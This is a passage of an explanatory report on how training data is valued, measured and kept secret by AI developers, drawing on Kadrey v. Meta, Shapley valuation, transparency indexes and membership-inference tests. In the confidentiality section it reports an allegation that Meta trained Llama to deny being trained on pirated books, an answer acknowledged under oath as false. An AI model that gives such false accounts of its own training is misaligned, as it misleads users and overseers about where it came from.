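| Gemini | 16% | 1.1 | 7% |
| Claude | 14% | 1.0 | 7% |
| Llama 8B | 4% | 0.1 | none detectable |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gets about three more names right in every hundred when the data is included in its training. The smaller Llama model did not measurably improve, presumably because it has too few parameters to store such details.

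The gains were larger for obscure books than for popular ones, as redundancy would lead one to expect. For books with over 1,000 reviews on the site Goodreads, the estimate was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. One likely reason is that the best-known books in the sample include older classics such as *The Catcher in the Rye*, which other writers have quoted for decades. A model may know such a book better than a bestseller from 2014, whether or not either is in Books3. If so, the year of publication affects scores in ways other than through inclusion in Books3, and the main estimates need more caution than their small margins of error suggest. Very recent books raise a similar problem, because people had little time to discuss them online before the models were trained. Controlling for reviews and ratings barely changed the results, which is some reassurance, but reviews are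 a rough measure of how often a book appears online.

The comparison is also weaker for models trained on LibGen, where Jia and Nagaraj got the full text of every book in their sample. Meta decided in 2023 to train on LibGen, so Llama 70B may well have seen many of the books in its supposedly untreated group. That would raise its average score and shrink the apparent effect of Books3, which is the pattern in the table. The same could be true of other developers' models if they were trained on shadow libraries, so the 7% to 9% figures may understate the value of having a book's text.

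Jia and Nagaraj argue that their results refute the idea that any one source has a negligible effect. The results do refute it for questions about the source itself. But the test doesn't measure whether a novel improves the model at anything else, and a developer would pay very little for three more correct names in a hundred.

### Making data instead of buying it

Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by a model. One approach is to have the model rewrite existing web pages. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini et al., 2024) found that training was about three times as fast when noisy web pages were mixed with rewritten versions, such as encyclopedia entries or questions and answers. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the company DatologyAI, reported training up to 7.7 times as fast as on open web text. DatologyAI sells data curation and so benefits from a high number, but both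 papers found that training was faster.

Rewriting still starts from pages that people wrote, and models trained only on other models' output do badly. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that when each generation was trained on text from the previous one, rare cases disappeared first and then quality collapsed. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) attributed the collapse to discarding the original data. When synthetic text was added to the human text instead of replacing it, the loss stayed bounded. A developer with a large stock of human writing can therefore add synthetic text to it quite safely, which reduces what it needs to spend on more human writing.

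Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, is an even cheaper substitute. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) fine-tuned an open model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from Google's Gemini. The resulting model beat o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, by up to 27% on competition mathematics. The developer of the stronger model paid for the data and compute, and the follower got much of the benefit for the price of some queries. A leading developer has no stronger model to copy, so it still needs tasks, experts or new text.

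Patel and Han left synthetic data out of their experiment. They consider it a crucial open question because people are not producing another internet's worth of data, and curating the existing internet can only help so much. They see no particular reason to expect synthetic data to fail.

### Data or algorithms?

Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by working out how much capability has grown and subtracting what extra compute explains. They call the remainder algorithmic progress, but it also includes gains from better data. By this measure, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the remainder might be better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misnomer. Epoch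 AI also warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could move certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Patel and Han's 44-fold gain over six years is about 1.9-fold a year, far below sixfold. Their experiment left out post-training, private data, unpublished methods and anything that helps only at large scale. Some mixture of these, or errors in the estimates, must explain the difference.

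The best evidence for crediting algorithms rather than data is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which examines an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, mostly from the switch from older designs called LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The switch improved efficiency more when developers used more compute. Before including this effect, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain from small experiments and other published results, and some readers concluded that better data accounted for the rest. In a forum reply headed *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data and not algorithms*, a co-author denied having claimed that data must explain the gap between the 7,000-fold and 22,000-fold figures.

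The two findings are more compatible than they first appear. Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the biggest algorithmic gain.

Measures of efficiency also miss much algorithmic work. Patel and Han stress that many model improvements made it possible to use more compute, by keeping very large training runs stable and within memory limits. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar point about keeping chips busy. A company that trains far bigger models than last year at the same share of its chips' peak speed would seem to have made no algorithmic progress, though its engineers had to work hard to keep that share from falling.

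Newer figures from inside the companies don't settle the question. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Better training text could have caused the faster fall, especially if it included more code like the test sample, but so could more compute or a better training method.

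Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and Kaplan's post attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. Kaplan is contrasting algorithms with compute, so the term would include better data, as it usually does. Anthropic's loss curve and capability scores also can't show how much of the progress came from data, because cleaner text and a better training method both produce a stronger model from the same compute.

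## How much is one source worth, and how much are all of them worth?

A developer can test the value of its data by removing one source or many at once, and the results can differ greatly. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an expert witness for Meta put the effect of a single book on a language model's benchmark scores at less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise", according to a Vanity Fair report quoted in a blog post by Vincent (2025). The court record also describes internal experiments in which some scores rose by about 5% when Meta added LibGen books to Llama's training data.

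### One book and many books

In *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta's lawyers argued that a licensing market could not form, partly because any individual book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution" to a model. They relied on a declaration by Meta's expert witness, Dr Ungar.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited some of the same paragraphs for what sounds like the opposite point. Judge Chhabria wrote that everyone agrees language models work better if they train on more high-quality material, so a whole book helps a model more than half of one. That benefit can still be far too small to measure.

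A novel of 100,000 tokens is about one part in 150 million of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. By the 2022 scaling formula, removing it would raise the loss by less than a billionth. Unless the benchmark asks about the book itself, as the name-cloze test does, any change seen after removing one book is almost entirely due to chance, such as the random order of the training text. So the 0.06% is probably a measure of the experiment's precision and far too high an estimate of an average book's contribution.

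The higher figures come from ablations, experiments that retrain a model with part of the data removed or replaced. *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025), a Business Insider article about an internal document in the court record, describes two in which Meta's researchers replaced part of Llama's pretraining data with LibGen books. The score on a benchmark called BoolQ rose by 4.5% with a mixture of science, technology and fiction books, and by 6% with fiction alone. On SIQA, a multiple-choice test about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, the gains reached 5.5%.

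BoolQ consists of 15,942 yes/no questions, each paired with a Wikipedia passage in which the model has to find the answer. One question is whether elves and humans can mate in *The Lord of the Rings*. Vincent told Business Insider that a model could know this for sure only if Tolkien's books were in its training data, which is doubtful because the model is given the passage. The gain more likely came from better reading in general, which fits the idea that books teach a model to follow a long text.

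The size of the gain is hard to interpret because Business Insider did not report how many books Meta used, what text they replaced, how large the model was, or whether the percentages are relative gains or percentage points. If the model began at 75%, a relative gain of 6% would be only 4.5 points. Because the books replaced other text, the experiments also measured only how much better books were than that text. Books would be worth more to a developer that had no other text to use instead.

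An earlier test at Meta, by contrast, found little benefit from LibGen fiction. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* quotes an internal document with results from December 2022, which concluded that "the upside from using these is negligible". Meta still decided to train on LibGen a few months later. The tests may have differed in the number of books, the size of the model or the choice of benchmarks.

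Even if the 6% is right, it is consistent with the claim about single books. If it means six points and came from 100,000 books, the average book contributed 0.00006 points, a thousandth of the 0.06% that Meta's expert could not tell from noise.

### Dividing the credit

Averaging works only if all the books are alike. For sources that differ, economists start from a function *v*(*S*), the value of the result when only the sources in the set *S* are used. For training data, *v*(*S*) could be the test score of a model trained on *S*, or the profit from selling it. The leave-one-out value of a source *i* is its marginal value, *v*(all sources) − *v*(all sources except *i*).

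Suppose a developer wants to sell a medical chatbot and has three possible sources of training data. A and B are medical libraries that cover the same material, and C is a large collection of general text that the model needs to learn to write sentences. The chatbot is worth 100 if the developer has C and at least one library, and nothing otherwise.

Without A, the developer still has B and C, so the leave-one-out value of A is 0, and so is that of B. Without C the chatbot is worthless, so the leave-one-out value of C is the full 100. But C alone is also worthless, because the developer still needs a medical library from somebody.

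The Shapley value deals with this by imagining that the sources arrive one at a time. Each gets credit for whatever it adds on arrival, and its final share is the average over every possible order:

Shapley value of *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(sources before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(sources before *i*)]

Three sources can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
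|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

The libraries now get something, because each is sometimes the first to join C. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out this rule in the early 1950s and proved that it is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, sources that contribute equally to every group get equal shares, a source that adds nothing to any group gets nothing, and a source's share for two tasks together is the sum of its shares for each.

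The Shapley value is still a poor guide to what happens if sources act together. If A withdraws, the developer loses nothing, but if A and B withdraw together, it loses 100, even though their Shapley values add up to only 33.3.

If the libraries merge and sell as one, there are two sources and the developer needs both, so each has a Shapley value of 50. Together the libraries gain 16.7 and C loses 16.7, although nobody's data has changed.

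The effect is larger when there are more substitutes. With 100 interchangeable libraries instead of two, C adds the whole 100 unless it arrives first, so its Shapley value is about 99. The libraries share the remaining 1, or about 0.01 each. If all 100 merged, they would again get 50. Novels are somewhat like these libraries, since most of them can stand in for one another. Leave-one-out values a single novel at nearly zero, and its Shapley value would be positive but probably tiny.

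### Data Shapley

Two Stanford researchers, James Zou and Amirata Ghorbani, turned the Shapley value into a way of valuing individual training examples, which they called Data Shapley. An exact calculation needs a separately trained model for every possible subset of the data. Twenty examples have about a million subsets, and each further example doubles the number. Stanford HAI's *Quantifying the Value of Data* (2021), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, explains that the researchers used thousands of random subsets instead. The standard algorithm works like this:

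1. Put the examples in a random order.
2. Train a model on the first example, then on the first two, then on the first three, and so on. Each time, score the model on a fixed test and credit the change in score to the example just added.
3. Stop when the score is within a small margin of what a model trained on all the data achieves. Give the remaining examples in this order a credit of zero.
4. Start again with a new random order, and average each example's credits over all the orders.

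The third step, called truncation, saves a lot of computing because returns diminish. After the first few hundred examples, each new one typically changes the score by less than the random variation between training runs, so calculating its contribution would mostly add noise. Truncation introduces a small error because the true contributions of later examples are not exactly zero.

In one experiment, Zou and Ghorbani ran a Google image search for seven types of skin lesion and trained a classifier on the unfiltered results. It performed badly. They then calculated each picture's Shapley value, judging performance against a high-quality reference. Removing the pictures with low values and retraining improved the classifier significantly.

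Another experiment concerned face recognition, where training sets often contain too many white men. The researchers valued each training picture by how much it improved the system's performance on the more varied faces found in actual use. Pictures of women and minorities had the highest values and pictures of white men the lowest, and giving the valuable pictures more weight in training improved the system. A picture of a white man has many substitutes in such a dataset, so it is usually added after similar pictures have already provided the same benefit.

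Both experiments are good evidence that Data Shapley can find bad or scarce data, but weaker evidence that it can set a price, because, as Zou says, the values depend on the task. If the face system had served only white men, the same pictures would have had very different values. A general-purpose language model has thousands of uses, and somebody would have to decide how much each one counts.

### Large models

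Data Shapley is practical for small models. For example, a dataset of 1,000 examples, valued using 3,000 random orders that are each truncated after about 200 examples, requires 600,000 training runs. If each run takes a second, as it might for a simple classifier, they take about a week in total. A leading language model takes weeks or months to train and costs many millions of dollars, so even a hundred full-size runs are infeasible.

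Developers can reduce the number of test models they need to train by valuing large blocks of data instead of single examples. Ten blocks, such as news, books and code, have 1,024 subsets. If each test model used a thousandth of the final model's compute, training one on every subset would use about as much compute as one full run. But a block's value may differ between small and large models, as Jia and Nagaraj's results for Llama 8B and Llama 70B suggest.

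Ablations at AI companies are usually a cheaper and cruder version of this. *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* reports that one Meta engineer mentioned on LinkedIn doing more than 100 of them for Llama 4 and earlier versions. A hundred runs would be enough to test every combination of only six sources. Most ablations probably also test something other than the value of a source, such as a new filter or a different mixture.

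*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang et al., 2025) presents a newer method that avoids retraining by calculating credit while the model trains. At each step, the method estimates how much each example in the current batch of text contributed to lowering the loss on a chosen test passage, divides the improvement according to Shapley's rule, and adds up the results over the run. Its fastest version adds hardly any training time, and the paper applies it to the pretraining of small language models.

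This method credits each example with its effect in the actual training run. To work out what it would lose without a source, a developer also needs to know what the other sources would have taught the model in its place. If the two medical libraries were mixed together at random, the method would credit each with roughly half of what the model learned about medicine. But the model would still learn all of it if one library were removed, and would learn none of it only if both were.

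The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, has built a model that makes it easy to remove a data source. In *FlexOlmo* (Shi et al., 2025), each data holder trains a separate module on its own data, and the developer combines the modules into one model. The developer can later switch off any module without retraining the rest. *FlexOlmo* tests this with seven specialised datasets on top of a model trained on public text. Seven modules have 128 combinations, so a developer could calculate Shapley values for all seven data holders by running its benchmarks 128 times. The results would apply only to a model built this way, and leading developers have so far mostly mixed their data together.

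### How large a group?

None of these methods determines what should count as one source. A source could be a sentence, a book, a publisher's list or all the books in the world. Vincent, who teaches computing science at Simon Fraser University, argues that there is no purely technical answer. For a market or a lawsuit, he thinks the right group is whichever creators can coordinate and bargain together.

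He writes that the 0.06% figure is relevant only if every author would negotiate alone. At the other extreme, all the creators in the world could negotiate together and claim credit for 100% of the model's performance, which is just as unrealistic. He would rather see developers and researchers calculate and publish values for economic sectors, individual firms, groups of firms and perhaps some interest groups.

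Meta's own argument gives him some support. Its lawyers said books differ from news and Reddit posts because a large news publisher owns decades of articles and can license them all at once, whereas licensing the same amount of text from trade books might take thousands of separate negotiations. They also said that some book publishers had too few titles to make a deal useful. Both points are about how many works one contract can cover.

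Suppose a book is worth $100 to a developer and negotiating a licence costs $500. No author will get a deal. If one organisation can license 10,000 such books together, they are worth $1 million, and the developer can afford to spend $100,000 on lawyers. In this example, licensing the books together removes the market failure that Meta described.

The effect of a small group is also hard to measure. AI researcher Lucas Beyer, whose criticism of the 0.06% figure Vincent endorses, pointed out that scores vary between experiments and depend on the model's size, the length of training and the exact benchmark. Suppose two runs on identical data typically differ from their average by 0.3 points, and 100,000 books together add six points, spread evenly among them. The table shows roughly how many runs would be needed with the books, and the same number without them, to distinguish their effect from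 chance.

| Books removed together | Effect (points) | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00006 | 200 million |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 6 | 1 |

Assuming an even spread overstates the effect of the smaller groups. With diminishing returns, removing 1,000 books from a large collection has less than a hundredth of the effect of removing them all, so measuring it would take more runs than estimated here. On these assumptions, nobody can measure the value of one author's books, but measuring the value of a large publisher's list is just about feasible.

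Repeating the measurement doesn't settle which benchmark to use. Novels may raise scores on BoolQ and do nothing for computer code. Authors would want to use reading tests and developers would prefer a wide average, and either choice is defensible. Running twenty benchmarks and reporting only the two that moved most also tends to exaggerate the effect. The public figures from Meta's ablations cover only BoolQ and SIQA.

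Valuing sources in larger groups is also a problem, because the values of complementary groups add up to more than the total, as with the two genes. In the chatbot example, the two libraries together are worth 100 and so is C, so what the developer would actually pay for the libraries or for C also depends on the other.

A group's bargaining power also depends on what it can withhold. According to *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, Meta decided not to go ahead with one supplier because 90% of the supplier's catalogue was already in LibGen, so the supplier could withhold only the other 10%.

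## Why is training data kept confidential?

The public knows about Meta's experiments with books only because authors sued the company and its internal documents became part of the court record. Most developers say little about which data they train on and almost nothing about what each source adds. Data holders also hide their data from anyone who hasn't paid for it, and often hide the price.

### How much developers disclose

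Researchers at several American universities score AI companies' openness each year in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions worth one point each. Twelve questions cover how a company acquired its data, including its five largest licensed sources and what it paid for them. Five more cover the data's size, languages and subjects, and whether any outsider can see or recreate it. On average, the companies earned 31% of the points for acquisition and 15% of those for the data's properties.

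| Company | How it acquired the data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |

Only IBM named its licensed sources, although the press has reported many licensing deals by other companies.

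The average over all 100 questions fell from 58 points in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall probably comes from changes to the questions, since the researchers kept only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. But the companies have also become less cooperative. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before. For Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI and three others, the researchers relied on public documents, so they may have missed a few disclosures.

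### What developers lose by disclosing

Disclosing training data can help competitors. Most developers can get the same web pages, so much of a developer's advantage comes from knowing which pages to keep and how to mix them with other sources. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) distinguishes data from ideas, which it defines as instructions for making something. By that definition, a developer's choice of sources, filters and proportions is an idea. It may fit on a few pages, and an engineer who changes jobs can take it along, so it is harder to guard than hundreds of terabytes of text. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold saving in compute at small scale, which gives a sense of what such choices are worth. Anyone could copy the text collections behind that saving because their makers had published them.

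Disclosure can also bring lawsuits. Meta's paper on Llama 1 listed its training data, including the pirated collection Books3. A few months later *The Atlantic* reported where Books3 had come from. Meta did not name the datasets for Llama 2 and 3. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, testified that this was "a decision by our legal department" and that he had no input, according to *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*. The brief also quotes the internal memo on using LibGen as saying "in no case would we disclose publicly that we had trained on libgen". According to the memo, press coverage of a dataset Meta knew to be pirated "may undermine our negotiating position with regulators".

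The authors also say that Meta trained Llama to deny that its data included pirated books, and that one of Meta's researchers acknowledged under oath that this answer was false. Pritt (2025), one of the authors' lawyers, adds in *Testimony of Maxwell V. Pritt*, a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, that Meta downloaded pirated files through rented Amazon servers so that nobody could trace the traffic to its own servers. Meta also deleted copyright notices from the books. It says it did so because repetitive boilerplate makes poor training text, which is plausible, since developers routinely remove such text.

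Meta (2025) argued in its reply brief that bad faith has little or no place in a fair-use defence, and that training on a pirated copy of a book is the same use as training on a library's scan. If that is right, hiding its use of LibGen gained Meta little in court. But the memo was about journalists and regulators, who can object to piracy whatever the courts say about fair use.

Developers have another reason to keep quiet about how much each source contributes, because measuring the contribution creates evidence that the source's owner can use. Meta's researchers found that books raised some benchmark scores by around 5%, and that result is now among the best evidence authors have that their books are worth paying for.

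Prices also stay lower in ordinary negotiations when sellers don't know what their data is worth to the developer. Suppose an archive would add $10 million to a developer's profits and its owner would accept anything over $1 million. An owner who knows both figures can hold out for about $5 million, but one who knows only its own minimum may settle for $1.5 million.

Contracts and privacy give developers more respectable reasons to keep training data confidential. Data suppliers often want their terms kept secret, and even the public version of the authors' brief redacts the names of publishers that negotiated with Meta. A developer that trains on users' conversations can't publish them without exposing the users. Publishing a dataset full of copyrighted books would also distribute copies of those books.

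These are good reasons not to release data, but weaker reasons not to describe it. A company can say that it trains on conversations from a particular product without revealing any of them. Wan and colleagues generally award the point even if a contract forbids a disclosure, provided the company is clear about the contract, so contracts can't explain most of the zeros in the table.

### "One single book"

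Developers may also worry that buying a licence will weaken their fair-use defence. According to a message quoted by the authors' lawyers, licensing a single book would leave Meta unable to "lean into" fair use. A copy of an *Atlantic* article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, attributes the remark to a director of engineering at Meta, who complained that "people don't realize" this.

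One of the four factors US courts weigh when deciding fair use is the effect of the copying on the market for the work. If developers routinely pay for books, an author can argue that a developer that doesn't pay has deprived them of a fee, and each licence is evidence that a market exists. Meta told the court that there was no market for licensing the authors' books as training data and that none was likely to develop, which would have been harder to argue after a string of large deals with publishers.

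Taken literally, the remark was wrong. Meta signed four small book deals in 2023 and still relied on fair use. By June 2024, according to the authors' brief, it planned to license 10% to 20% of Llama 4's text. Meta estimated that OpenAI was spending well over $230 million a year on licences, and OpenAI has also relied on fair use in its copyright cases. A developer can say that it pays for convenience, fresh material or reliable access without conceding that the law requires it to pay.

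The remark is also weak evidence of why Meta stopped licensing, because it came from an engineer and the court gave a different explanation. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), says that Meta abandoned licensing because it would be "more difficult than anticipated". Still, the message shows that at least one senior employee saw a legal disadvantage in buying data. Anyone who shares that view has a reason to keep their own data purchases confidential.

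### Which reason matters most?

The differences between companies that disclose their data and those that don't fit both explanations, fear of lawsuits and fear of competitors. The three companies that scored highest on acquisition, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, all sell mainly to other businesses. On everything that goes into a model, including data and computing power, the four business-focused companies in the index earned about five times as many points as the others. Business customers have reason to ask where a model's data came from, since they don't want to be drawn into a lawsuit over it. But IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer weren't competing to build the most capable model, so rivals also had less to learn from them.

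Companies that release their models for anyone to download offer a better test of whether competition or legal risk explains the secrecy. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released the models in the index this way, giving rivals something far more expensive to produce than a list of sources. Yet they scored 17% to 33% for disclosing how they acquired their data. All three published the data's size, which is of little use to an author who wants to sue. This suggests that legal risk matters more than competition, at least for naming sources. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a rival can use a downloaded model without learning how to train a better one.

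Only IBM named suppliers of its licensed data, although naming a supplier that a developer has paid doesn't reveal any infringement. Competition, confidentiality clauses and reluctance to show that a market exists are all better explanations for the other developers' secrecy about licensed data than fear of being caught.

The reasons companies give in public are of limited help. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld details of how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Wan and colleagues left out of the index ten companies that they had contacted but that didn't take part. One said its staff were too busy, and another said it wasn't an AI developer. A third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the index's three highest overall scores went to such companies. None of these explanations includes copyright.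 Companies are more candid in internal documents, but these are public mostly for companies that authors have sued, so they probably make legal risk look more important across the industry than it is.

Wan and colleagues think copyright litigation discourages openness about data and competition discourages openness about computing power. But they say neither can explain a range from 0% to 100%, which they attribute largely to the companies' own choices. The Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit behind FlexOlmo, publishes the text used to train its OLMo models, so full disclosure is possible. However, it has few sales to lose, and the index leaves out nonprofits for a similar reason.

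Legal risk is probably the main reason developers don't name their sources of copyrighted text. Competition is probably the bigger reason they don't disclose their filters and data mixtures, which would help a rival but are of little interest to a plaintiff.

### Testing a model from outside

Outsiders can sometimes find out what a developer won't tell them. Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a particular text. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tried this on three OpenAI models with 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical manuals. Their method, called DE-COP, is a multiple-choice quiz:

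1. Take a passage of about 120 words from a book, and have a different model write three paraphrases of it.
2. Ask the model under test which of the four versions is the original. Repeat the question with the versions in all 24 possible orders, so that a habit of choosing the first answer doesn't affect the result.
3. Average the share of correct answers over all the passages from the book.
4. Compare books published before the model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training data, with books published afterwards.

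The last step is needed because good models can often identify human prose that they have never seen. GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time for books published after its training cutoff, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

Rosenblat and colleagues summarise the comparison with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one. An AUROC of 0.5 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation. On text behind O'Reilly's paywall, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.82, based on 19 older books and 5 newer ones. The smaller GPT-4o Mini got 0.56 and the earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo got 0.54, both close to chance.

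The comparison group has only five newer books, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.82 runs from 0.60 to 0.96. GPT-4o could also have learned from excerpts of the older books, which had more time to spread around the web. Or the writing in older books may differ in some way that makes the quiz easier. GPT-4o Mini has the same cutoff and showed no such effect, which counts against this explanation, but a smaller model may remember less.

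GPT-4o's AUROC was lower on the free previews, at 0.64. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared more closely matched passages, and they now call it only suggestive evidence that OpenAI had accessed paywalled text. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, runs the publisher, which would benefit if developers had to pay for its books.

The study is fair evidence that GPT-4o was trained on a good deal of text from these books, but weak evidence about how OpenAI got it. All the books tested were in LibGen, and Pritt told the Senate that OpenAI had used LibGen.

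The quiz will probably become less useful as models improve. Once a model can pick out human writing almost every time, having read the passage before can hardly raise its score, and Rosenblat and colleagues think the difference between single passages could disappear at a baseline of about 96%. OpenAI also made their work easier by showing users the probabilities its models assigned to possible answers, which a developer can stop doing. Lawsuits have revealed far more than the quiz has. The evidence about Meta and LibGen came from documents and sworn testimony, and a quiz could not have shown who approved the download.

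### Why data holders are secretive

A buyer can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, but once they have seen it they no longer need to buy it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, known as Arrow's information paradox, in 1962. It is especially awkward for sellers of training data, because a developer judges a dataset by training a model on it, which requires a copy.

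Sellers can partly get around the problem by offering a sample. In 2023, Meta exchanged draft "data evaluation" agreements with publishers that would have given it a representative sample of their ebooks in every genre. A sample shows whether the files are clean and well written, but it is less useful for measuring how much they improve a model. On the earlier estimate, that effect becomes practical to measure only at around 10,000 books, and few publishers would hand over that many as a free trial.

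O'Reilly Media also gives readers the first 1,500 characters of every chapter and all of chapters one and four for free. This free text made up about 18% of the passages used to test GPT-4o. A reader who wants to learn a programming language will probably need the rest, but an AI developer can train on the free part without buying anything.

Data is also very hard to take back. A publisher whose contract has ended can't be sure that the developer has deleted every copy. Even if the developer has, the model's parameters still reflect the text, and the only reliable way to remove that influence is to train the model again. FlexOlmo's removable modules avoid the retraining, but few models work that way.

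Most holders therefore try to control the first copy. Paywalls restrict it to customers. Contracts limit what a customer may do with the data and often keep the price secret, so the next buyer can't demand the same discount. Public websites can use a robots.txt file to list pages that crawlers should avoid, but crawlers can ignore it.

Many sites have started to object to crawling. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues examined C4, a widely used collection of web text, and similar collections. In less than a year, robots.txt files had come to restrict about 5% of the text, measured in tokens, according to a passage that Rosenblat and colleagues quote. Nearly 45% came from sites whose terms of service restricted its use in some way. The gap may exist because adding a clause to the terms of service is easier than turning away crawlers that also bring visitors from search engines.

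These figures are more than two years old, and they measure what sites allow rather than what developers have. Anyone who downloaded C4 before the restrictions still has all of it. Blocking crawlers mostly affects new text and new developers, so it may protect established companies from competition.

### Firms that hoard data

Jones and Tonetti ask what happens when firms own data that could be useful to all of them. In their simple model, each of *N* firms makes its own version of a product, such as a self-driving car. A firm with *L* workers and *D* units of data produces

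*Y* = *D*^η × *L*

where η (eta) measures how much data matters. Every unit that customers use generates one unit of data, as each trip in a self-driving car does. The data available to a firm is then

*D* = (α*x* + (1 − α)*sN*) × *Y*

where *x* is the share of its own data that the firm may use, *s* is the share of other firms' data that it can get, and α is the weight of its own data relative to theirs. Because data is nonrival, *s* can be 100% for every firm at once.

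Suppose there are ten firms, α is 0.5, η is 0.1 and each firm uses all its own data (these values are invented). The bracket equals 0.5 if no firm shares its data and 5.5, or 11 times as much, if every firm shares all of it. Full sharing therefore multiplies output by 11^(0.1/0.9), an increase of about 30% with the same workers. Most of the increase comes directly from the extra data, and the rest comes from higher output generating still more data.

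A firm may refuse to sell its training data because the buyer could use it to replace the firm. Suppose a rival offers $20 million to a firm worth $1 billion, and the sale would add three percentage points to the chance that the rival takes over the firm's entire market. The expected loss is $30 million, so the firm refuses. Its customers would lose little if the rival's product were equally good, so the refusal protects the firm at the expense of everyone who would have gained from better products.

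Similarly, Meta's engineering teams apparently competed with one another and refused to share training data, according to the authors' brief. One engineer asked for the copy of LibGen that another team had downloaded in 2022, got no response, and downloaded LibGen again.

Jones and Tonetti compare firm ownership of data with a system in which consumers own the data about themselves. Consumers don't suffer when one company displaces another, so they have no reason to hold data back from a company's rivals. They weigh the loss of privacy against the money and sell to many buyers. In the paper's numerical example, the outcome is close to the best possible one over a broad range of assumptions. Banning the sale of data protects privacy but may do more harm than good. The paper gives the example of software that detects skin cancer. Each hospital might train it only on its own patients' images,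 when it could learn from every patient in the country.

Jones and Tonetti assume that consumers can't commit to selling their data to only one company. If consumers could, that company could pay extra for exclusivity, and hoarding would return. The assumption is reasonable for location data that a dozen apps collect at once, but less reasonable for a publisher, which can sign an exclusive contract and be sued for breaking it.

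Consumers who own their data may also sell too much of it. A driver who sells location data is paid partly for what it reveals about other drivers, but bears only part of the loss of privacy.

The model fits medical records and chatbot conversations better than it fits books. It assumes that data is a by-product of something people do anyway, but a novel may take years of work that the author would not do without the prospect of income. Authors, like firms, can also fear being displaced. A novelist who expects a language model to produce competing novels has a reason to withhold their books from every developer, so giving creators control would not necessarily lead to wide sharing.

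## Can developers be made to say what they trained on?

The European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, and California has had a similar rule since January 2026. Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the Grok models, has sued to block the California law, arguing in part that information about its training data is a trade secret.

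### What counts as a trade secret

California and federal law both define a trade secret as, roughly, information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. This definition is broad. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) counts research ideas, business strategies and even the knowledge that something doesn't work. A company can treat information as a trade secret without registering it, and a court usually decides whether it qualifies only if someone brings a case.

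Developers can usually show that they take reasonable steps to keep their training data secret. According to *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI's staff sign confidentiality agreements and can open a dataset only while a project requires it. It is harder to show that the secrecy is valuable, and whether it is depends on the kind of information.

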